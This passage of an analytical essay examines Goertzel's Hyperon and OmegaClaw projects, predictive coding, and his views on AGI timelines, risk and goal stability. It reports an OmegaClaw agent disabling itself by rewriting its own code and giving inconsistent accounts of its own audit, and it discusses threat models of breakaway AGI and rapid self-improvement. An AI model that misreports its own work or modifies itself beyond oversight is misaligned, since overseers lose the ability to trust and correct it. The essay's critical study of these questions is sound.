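Here s(AB) is the share of A that belongs to B, and s(B) is the share of the whole population that belongs to B. The rule assumes that nurses who work nights are as likely to sleep badly as anyone else who works nights, and that the same holds for those who don't work nights. If only 60% of the nurses on nights slept badly, the correct answer would be 0.51.

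The Atomspace can store the premises and the rule along with the conclusion, so someone who disagrees can see which number or assumption to challenge. If a new survey lowers the 90% figure to 70%, the system can find the conclusions that depended on it and recalculate them, and this one falls from 0.75 to 0.60.

An LLM might write out the same calculation, but its written steps may not match the computation inside the network that produced the answer. If the LLM runs the formula as a program, it differs less from Hyperon, because anyone can inspect the program. Hyperon's remaining advantage is that it can keep the links between premises and conclusions for later use, though the premises may still be false.

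### Where the language model fits

In Goertzel's 2023 design, the LLM sits in a "Neural Space", a part of the system that other components can query in the same way as an Atomspace. Software translates between natural language and MeTTa, so a logical process can query the LLM and the LLM can look things up in the Atomspace. Goertzel also suggests linking atoms directly to patterns of activity inside the network. With OthelloGPT, for example, an atom for a square on the board could link to the neurons whose activity represents that square.

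The two parts could also train each other. The system would translate text from the LLM into logic, draw new conclusions from it, translate those back into text and retrain the LLM on the result. This could spread errors as well as knowledge, since a mistranslated sentence would become a premise and later a training example.

Potapov used chess to illustrate why he thought a looser connection would fail. An LLM asked to play chess can hand the game to a specialist program such as MuZero. But if the user wants checkmate with a rook, or wants the same type of piece to move on two boards at once, the LLM cannot pass that request on, because it has no access to the specialist's representation of the game. He concluded that language, planning and game play need a shared representation. The problem is real, but a current LLM agent can read the board after every move, write its own search program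 and add the user's condition to it. Astra's symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games show that an LLM can create at least some shared representations when it needs them.

### OmegaClaw

OmegaClaw is the first Hyperon system that an ordinary user can easily talk to. Goertzel liked OpenClaw but thought its code was a mess, so he challenged Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, to make a better version in MeTTa. OmegaClaw combines an LLM from an outside provider, Anthropic by default, with an Atomspace that serves as working and long-term memory. Its core is about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core*. The system runs continuously, sets its own goals and can change its skills, memory and logic while running. Its developers strongly advise users to isolate it and give it as few permissions as possible.

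Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw sometimes disabled itself by rewriting its own code, and that it also misunderstood what users wanted and did the wrong thing. The team originally let it edit the running system, but it now tests each change on a clone of itself first. This should catch edits that crash the program, but it may miss one that gradually corrupts the memory, because the clone could still pass a short trial.

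*Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes a different failure, involving the first OmegaClaw agent, which the team calls Max Botnick. Hammer asked the agent to audit its beliefs about itself. It recorded seven, and by its own account five were found to be inflated when a colleague challenged them. Goertzel later gave the agent a mathematical paper on honesty that he had produced mainly with GPT-5.5 Pro. The agent objected that the main theorem assumed a system could detect its own contradictions, and it cited the failed audit as evidence that it could not.

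Goertzel accepted the objection and added scheduled audits that compare beliefs from different contexts. In the revised theorem, θ is the fraction of hidden contradictions that these audits expose. If θ is zero, no penalty for dishonesty, however large, can help, because the system cannot avoid faults it does not detect.

Goertzel sees this exchange as a case of grounding, in which the agent connected abstract mathematics with its own past behaviour. But the agent's account of that past was inconsistent. It first reported that the colleague had exposed five of the seven beliefs, then reported two, and used the second number to estimate θ at 0.286. Goertzel does not comment on the difference. He writes in his subtitle that the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly", but the agent said in its last message on the subject that the new audit code was not running in its main loop.

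It is also unclear how much the Atomspace contributed. An LLM with a text file describing the failed audit might have raised the same objection. Goertzel calls the symbolic layer "thin but real" and does not compare the agent with a version that lacks it. OmegaClaw also depends on the arrangement he criticises in commercial products, an LLM whose weights do not change and which reads from an external memory, although its memory has more structure than a text file.

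### Predictive coding in place of backpropagation

Goertzel wants to change that by training the network with predictive coding instead of backpropagation. Backpropagation works from a single error at the network's output. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next layer, and the difference between the predicted and actual activity is a local error.

During training, the software sets the first layer to the input and the last to the correct answer. It then adjusts the activity of the layers between them to reduce the total error:

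E = Σ ½‖x<sub>l</sub> − f(W<sub>l</sub>x<sub>l−1</sub>)‖²

In this formula, x<sub>l</sub> is the activity of layer *l*, W<sub>l</sub> is the set of weights leading into it, and f is the function that turns the weighted input into a prediction. Once the activities settle, the software changes each weight using only the error and activity at the two ends of its connection, so no separate error signal has to travel back from the output.

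Goertzel blames backpropagation for many of LLMs' limitations. His teams are building FabricPC, a software framework that he hopes will do for predictive coding what PyTorch and TensorFlow did for ordinary neural networks. He told Shapira that he would keep a pre-trained LLM but use predictive coding for the reinforcement learning on top of it. The weights trained this way could then change while OmegaClaw worked with a user. He thinks human-level AGI will probably require an upgrade of this kind.

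But local updates do not automatically prevent forgetting. If the network uses the same weights for law and chemistry, a local change that improves one can still damage the other. Predictive coding also takes extra computation because it has to adjust the activities repeatedly for each example. Lin and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting while still using backpropagation, so the choice of learning algorithm may matter less than Goertzel believes. He acknowledges that researchers have not yet scaled up the alternatives.

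### The evidence for Hyperon and for hybrids

Goertzel told Shapira that OmegaClaw's improvements do not necessarily show up on benchmarks. He compared it with the original ChatGPT, which he said was not the best on any benchmark but was "plainly super cool". He also said ChatGPT came second or third on many benchmarks, but he gave no comparable scores for OmegaClaw.

In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written after the AGI-26 conference in San Francisco, Goertzel admits that his team does not yet have a set of tests for judging progress towards general intelligence. He proposes to build one and then add mechanisms to OmegaClaw one at a time, comparing each new version with the old one under the same conditions. With three mechanisms, the team would test all eight combinations, from none to all three, to separate their individual effects from their combined effects. He would not accept a single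 impressive demonstration as evidence of progress, so the conversation with Max does not meet his standard.

These tests would also address a weakness in the theory behind Hyperon. Goertzel thinks twenty mechanisms working together might perform far better than any nineteen of them. By itself, this idea would let him blame any disappointing result on a missing part. But he also expects each worthwhile mechanism to improve some measurements as soon as the team adds it, so even an unfinished design can fail a test.

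AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks, provides some independent evidence for hybrids. Case and Danger tested it on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. AlexNot uses evolutionary search, guided by built-in pattern detectors, to find short programs that reproduce the examples.

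It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set for $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the previous year's contest, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of the contest site Kaggle. They conclude that the two work better together than either does alone. Large commercial LLMs have scored much higher on ARC-AGI-2, but they cost far more per puzzle.

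AlexNot supports Goertzel's view that program search is a useful and neglected method. It provides less evidence about Hyperon because it does not use the Atomspace. It is also loosely combined with NVARC, whereas Goertzel argues that AGI needs close integration through a shared memory.

Critics can also point to Hyperon's long history. Goertzel began working on Webmind, an early ancestor, in the late 1990s. Its successor, Novamente, led to the open-source release of OpenCog in 2008. None of these projects produced a system comparable in ability to current LLMs. Goertzel replies that nobody with enough money made a serious attempt. He told Shapira that around 2007 he was giving talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", and that humanity "certainly didn't" try.

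The reply has some merit, since neural networks also progressed slowly for decades while computing power was scarce. But the project faced obstacles besides money. Goertzel and colleagues report that the old OpenCog was hard to use and scale, and much slower than neural-network software when the team connected the two. They also admit failing to build a large community of developers.

Goertzel observes that investors put serious money into a technology only after it has proved itself in practice. Neural networks did so by producing measurable gains as they grew. He says that Hyperon's scalable infrastructure now "basically works" after three years of development, and his team has begun moving its older prototypes onto it. If he is right about the infrastructure, the next few years should test the design much more fairly than the previous twenty-five did.

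## What the view implies for AI risk

Goertzel thinks LLMs will not become AGI, but he does not conclude that AGI, or any danger from it, is far off. He expects AGI to arrive by another route around 2029 and to become far more capable within about a year. He is optimistic because he believes people can build a system that cares about them.

### Policy for language models

In his 2023 paper, Goertzel called it "dubious" to raise the risk of human extinction over the LLMs of the day, which he considered far from human-level AGI. If a later system combined an LLM with other methods and reached that level, he expected it to differ so much from a pure LLM that it would need different handling. He expected LLMs to cause harm through misinformation, indiscriminate release of dangerous information, and job losses. He attributed much of this harm to the gaps he had found in the models, so he thought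 AI closer to AGI would remedy many of the problems if people built it thoughtfully.

People who agree about what LLMs lack can still disagree about policy. In April 2023, prominent figures in AI and technology signed a petition for a six-month pause in training larger LLMs. The paper lists Goertzel as its only author, but its ethics section mentions two authors, one who signed the petition and one who spoke out against it.

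Goertzel has since linked low capability less closely to low risk. He told Shapira that AI below human level could kill everyone. His example was a future version of Claude Code connected to American military systems, where a bug could give it control of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. He acknowledged that people might dispute whether this would kill all of humanity or only a large part of it. It is hard to judge an LLM's danger from its distance from AGI without also knowing what people have connected it to.

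### Timelines and the need for a new paradigm

Goertzel takes the 2029 date from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated the growth of computing power in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Goertzel told Shapira that AGI might come as early as 2027 or as late as 2032. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he rules out scaled-up LLMs as a route to AGI but expects the trends behind them to keep producing new AI technologies. He thinks some combination of these will probably yield AGI roughly on Kurzweil's schedule.

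Goertzel expects progress after the first AGI to be much faster than Kurzweil predicted. An AGI that programs as well as people could rewrite its own software, which Goertzel thinks might make it 10 to 100 times more efficient on the same hardware. Improved chips could bring a similar gain a year or two later. He therefore expects a significantly superhuman system within 6 to 12 months of the first AGI, and one far beyond people after another year or two. The only reason he gives for expecting the first step to take months rather than a week is that the AGI might be cautious about altering itself.

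His forecasting record is little help in judging these dates. His ten-year forecast from around 2007 was conditional on a serious effort, so the missed deadline did not refute it. The 2029 forecast has no such condition. When Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known how hard humanity would try, Goertzel answered that the curves already reflected investors' caution. He also considers the date compatible with either scaling LLMs or combining many methods, so AGI in 2029 would not show that he was right about LLMs.

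Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* explains why doubts about LLMs need not imply long timelines. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will last about *t* more. Transformers are nine years old, so an equally important advance has about an even chance of arriving within nine years. A formula that fits the post's figures puts the probability of waiting longer than *x* years at *t* / (*t* + *x*), so the chance of arrival reaches 25% after *t* / 3 years. That is three years for an advance as big as the transformer and just over five for one as big as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010.

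Two past advances are weak evidence for a forecast, and researchers would still need time to make a new idea work. Astral Codex Ten replies that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the laboratories now have the computing power. Goertzel has even less reason to expect a long wait, because he thinks the necessary ideas already exist and only need combining. But his own attempts to combine them have gone slowly, which is a reason to doubt that the wait will be short.

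### The dangerous interval

Goertzel divides the future into three stages: before AGI, between AGI and superintelligence, and after superintelligence. He places the greatest danger in the middle stage, when people will be trying to use systems at or slightly above human level for their own ends. In 2010 he was already more afraid of "nasty humans" using early AGI for destruction than of an AGI suddenly improving itself.

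One such danger is an arms race. If the United States and China each controlled an AGI, each would have a reason to make its AGI improve itself faster than the other's. Goertzel relies on caution to slow this self-improvement, and a race would remove that caution. Companies might also build the first AGI to increase their own wealth and power and neglect to make it compassionate.

Mass unemployment is another danger. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel expects rich countries to adopt something like a universal basic income, but asks who would pay for one in the Central African Republic. In the 2025 post, he warns that displacement in poorer countries could lead to global terrorism and fascist crackdowns. Early AGI would then develop in conditions that make a bad outcome much more likely.

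Goertzel is more hopeful about the final stage. He imagines a "mindplex", a network of superintelligences more unified than a society but less so than a single mind. Its members could exchange parts of their minds directly, and he argues that agents who share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents who hide them. But he agrees with Shapira that a mindplex could be malevolent, so cooperation among AIs does not by itself protect people.

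When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel answered "π percent", because he thinks there is no rational way to estimate it. He did say that 0.0001% felt too low, given the nuclear weapons that already exist. Shapira said the number matters because if civilisation had an 80% chance of catastrophe this century without AGI, even a dangerous AGI might be worth attempting, whereas a 10% chance would be a reason for caution. Goertzel replied that he could not give a believable figure and that having one would not change what he does.

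Goertzel's choices still depend on a comparison of risks. He says he has become "somewhat convinced" that beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself. He would also double the speed of all AI research if he could, because he expects his own group to finish first. If he is wrong about that, the dangerous period would come sooner, with the people he distrusts in control.

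### From the "Scary Idea" to "everyone dies"

Goertzel's dispute with Yudkowsky began in 2000, when Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind and urged the staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about its safety. Goertzel later became director of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, since renamed MIRI. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he objected to the institute's view that advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He had found no clear argument for this view, so he assembled one from four premises he often heard.

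| Premise | Goertzel's answer in 2010 | His position in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A mind picked at random would be very unlikely to care about people | Plausible, but unproven | Probably true, but irrelevant because nobody will pick one at random |
| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly similar values could soon lose them | Doubtful, since human values have changed often and survived | A full match is unnecessary if the AGI never does people catastrophic harm |
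| Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, and people could do little to stop it | Possible, with unknown odds | Large gains are likely within 6 to 12 months, though nobody knows the speed |
| Without a provably friendly design, the result will probably not respect people's right to exist | Unknown; it depends on the design | A well-designed superintelligence would probably stay benevolent |

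Goertzel has always accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, but he objects to treating that outcome as nearly certain. He has, however, moved closer to his opponents' view that AGI will improve itself quickly, which would leave less time to correct a mistake in its design.

Yudkowsky and Soares also limit their claim, arguing that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Developers grow today's AI through training instead of specifying how it works, and the two writers think this can produce aims that nobody intended. Goertzel's point about random minds does not address this, because training need not be random to produce unintended aims.

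The condition could be common ground, since Goertzel also considers current methods unsuitable and wants an architecture built for self-understanding and moral agency. But his own work may still fall under the condition. OmegaClaw depends on a commercial LLM for much of its ability, and his plan to retrain such models with predictive coding would still grow the network through training.

Goertzel does not accept provable safety as the alternative. In 2010 he argued that a proof about a real machine would rest on physical theories that might later change, and that nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any powerful system with limited computing resources would be partly unpredictable. His own design for a provably safe AGI, called GOLEM, needed too much computation to be practical.

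*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a family of methods for giving AI systems safety guarantees, in which a verifier would check a system against a mathematical model of the world and a specification of acceptable effects. Goertzel responded that May with a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept", a stronger objection than his earlier claim that such proofs were infeasible. By 2026 he was more sympathetic to formal methods. He told Shapira that formally modelling the human world would be a very interesting research programme, and that the lack of such a model was the main obstacle to proving anything about how an early AGI's goals would change.

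### Whether intelligence brings better values

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any goal. Goertzel told Shapira that this is probably true but called it "a very dishonest and misleading idea". He thinks goals develop together with the rest of a mind, so the important question is which combinations are likely in practice. Shapira agreed that the kind of AI people will actually build matters most. They therefore disagree less about the thesis than about how hard it is to build a benevolent AI.

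As evidence that intelligence and values are linked, Goertzel points out that mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that people extend compassion more widely than most other mammals do. But mammals also evolved to care for their young, which could explain much of their compassion even if intelligence has no general effect on values. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*, he observes that most of the people who caused massive destruction were not psychopaths and shared broad human values. This makes it hard to be very confident that an intelligent and broadly humane mind will be safe.

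His other evidence, from the 2025 post, is that training can meaningfully influence how LLMs behave, which suggests to him that AI can learn values. However, if developers can train similar models to behave well or badly, this supports the orthogonality thesis. Two articles Goertzel published in 2023 illustrate that a system can know what people consider right without being committed to it. One is on how well AI predicts human ethical judgements, and the other is on how well ChatGPT imitates "anti-morality and ethical fakery".

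If LLMs are the wrong kind of mind, their behaviour, good or bad, reveals little about the values of a real AGI. If an LLM agent attacked a real software project, Goertzel could reasonably reply that Hyperon would have different motives, but then he could not use well-behaved LLMs as evidence for his side.

Shapira's main objection is that an AI pursuing its own goals could prevent people from achieving theirs, even if it is not hostile, because they share a world. He expects AI to become steadily better at steering events towards its goals. Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe" and predicted that a superintelligence would not be much concerned with goals or resources. He compared it to himself on a playground, where he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at every game but has little interest in doing so. But the children are safe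 with him because he cares about them, and the dispute is over whether a superintelligence would care about people.

He also compares aligning an AI to raising a child, which he says is not that hard. Shapira replied that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is inborn. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is inborn and said developers would have to build its equivalent into an AGI, with compassion among its top-level goals. He considers this an engineering achievement on the scale of a laptop or a bridge. But evolution gave children that capacity, and nobody has yet shown how to build it into a machine.

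### Keeping goals stable

Even an AGI with good goals might lose them while rewriting itself. Goertzel spent much of 2025 on the mathematics of this problem and told Shapira that he had found an argument for stability based on fixed points. A fixed point is a state that a process, in this case self-modification, leaves unchanged. He argues that a compassionate system with the right architecture will probably choose changes that preserve its compassion.

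The argument works only above a certain level of intelligence and resources. A superintelligence could simulate how the relevant part of the world would develop after a proposed change, and reject the change if the result conflicted with its goals. A system barely at human level cannot model itself and the world well enough to do this. It can reason about the likely effects or try the change on a copy of itself, as OmegaClaw now does, but neither offers the same assurance. Goertzel said he had not convinced himself that stability could be made "provably true at the early stages".

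This is a serious gap, because Goertzel considers the early stages the most dangerous. Stability at a later stage helps only if the system's goals are still good when it gets there. Goertzel has also tried to show that a superintelligence that starts out nasty would become compassionate, but he admits he has not succeeded. Shapira worries that an early version could settle permanently on goals that are terrible for people, and Goertzel's mathematics does not rule this out.

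### Decentralisation as a safety measure

Goertzel relies largely on spreading control of AGI among many people to reduce the risk during the dangerous period. In the 2025 post, he argued that an AGI shaped by thousands or millions of people would be less likely to have narrow, destructive goals. He also warned that fear of AGI could drive development underground or hand control to a small elite.

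*Avoiding AGI Catastrophe* develops the case in reply to Anthropic, which wants the option of a verifiable pause, and OpenAI, which wants the United States to lead and defensive uses of AI to stay ahead of offensive ones. Goertzel argues that the safety of open or closed development depends on seven conditions: whether AGI needs giant computing centres, whether people can see what it is doing, how fast it improves itself, whether someone can run a separate copy, whether the shared network stays ahead of such copies, whether AI favours attack or defence, and whether those in charge are well-meaning and competent.

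A verifiable pause requires large facilities that inspectors can find. Goertzel says that Hyperon can run on ordinary computers around the world, so inspectors would have no obvious place to look. Safety would then depend on keeping breakaway copies weaker than the original. He expects the original network to stay stronger because of its shared and constantly updated knowledge, its many cooperating agents and its records of their reputations. Someone who stole the code would not get these. He adds that people could read Hyperon's chains of inference, while a closed laboratory's model is largely opaque.

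Goertzel concedes that a breakaway AGI one-tenth as capable as the network might still be able to design a pathogen that kills most of humanity, and that no later response could recall it. He also concedes that a state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages for itself, and that wealthy participants might take over the network's governance. He argues that secrecy would not reliably prevent these outcomes either, because spies and reverse engineers would eventually obtain a closed laboratory's work.

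That comparison leaves out the effect of his own project. Goertzel treats the loss of the chokepoint as a fact that policy must accept, but he also says his architecture would cause it. Governments may still be able to enforce a pause if AGI needs giant computing centres, but if Hyperon succeeds on ordinary hardware, Goertzel will have helped remove that option before anyone knows how to keep an early AGI's goals stable.
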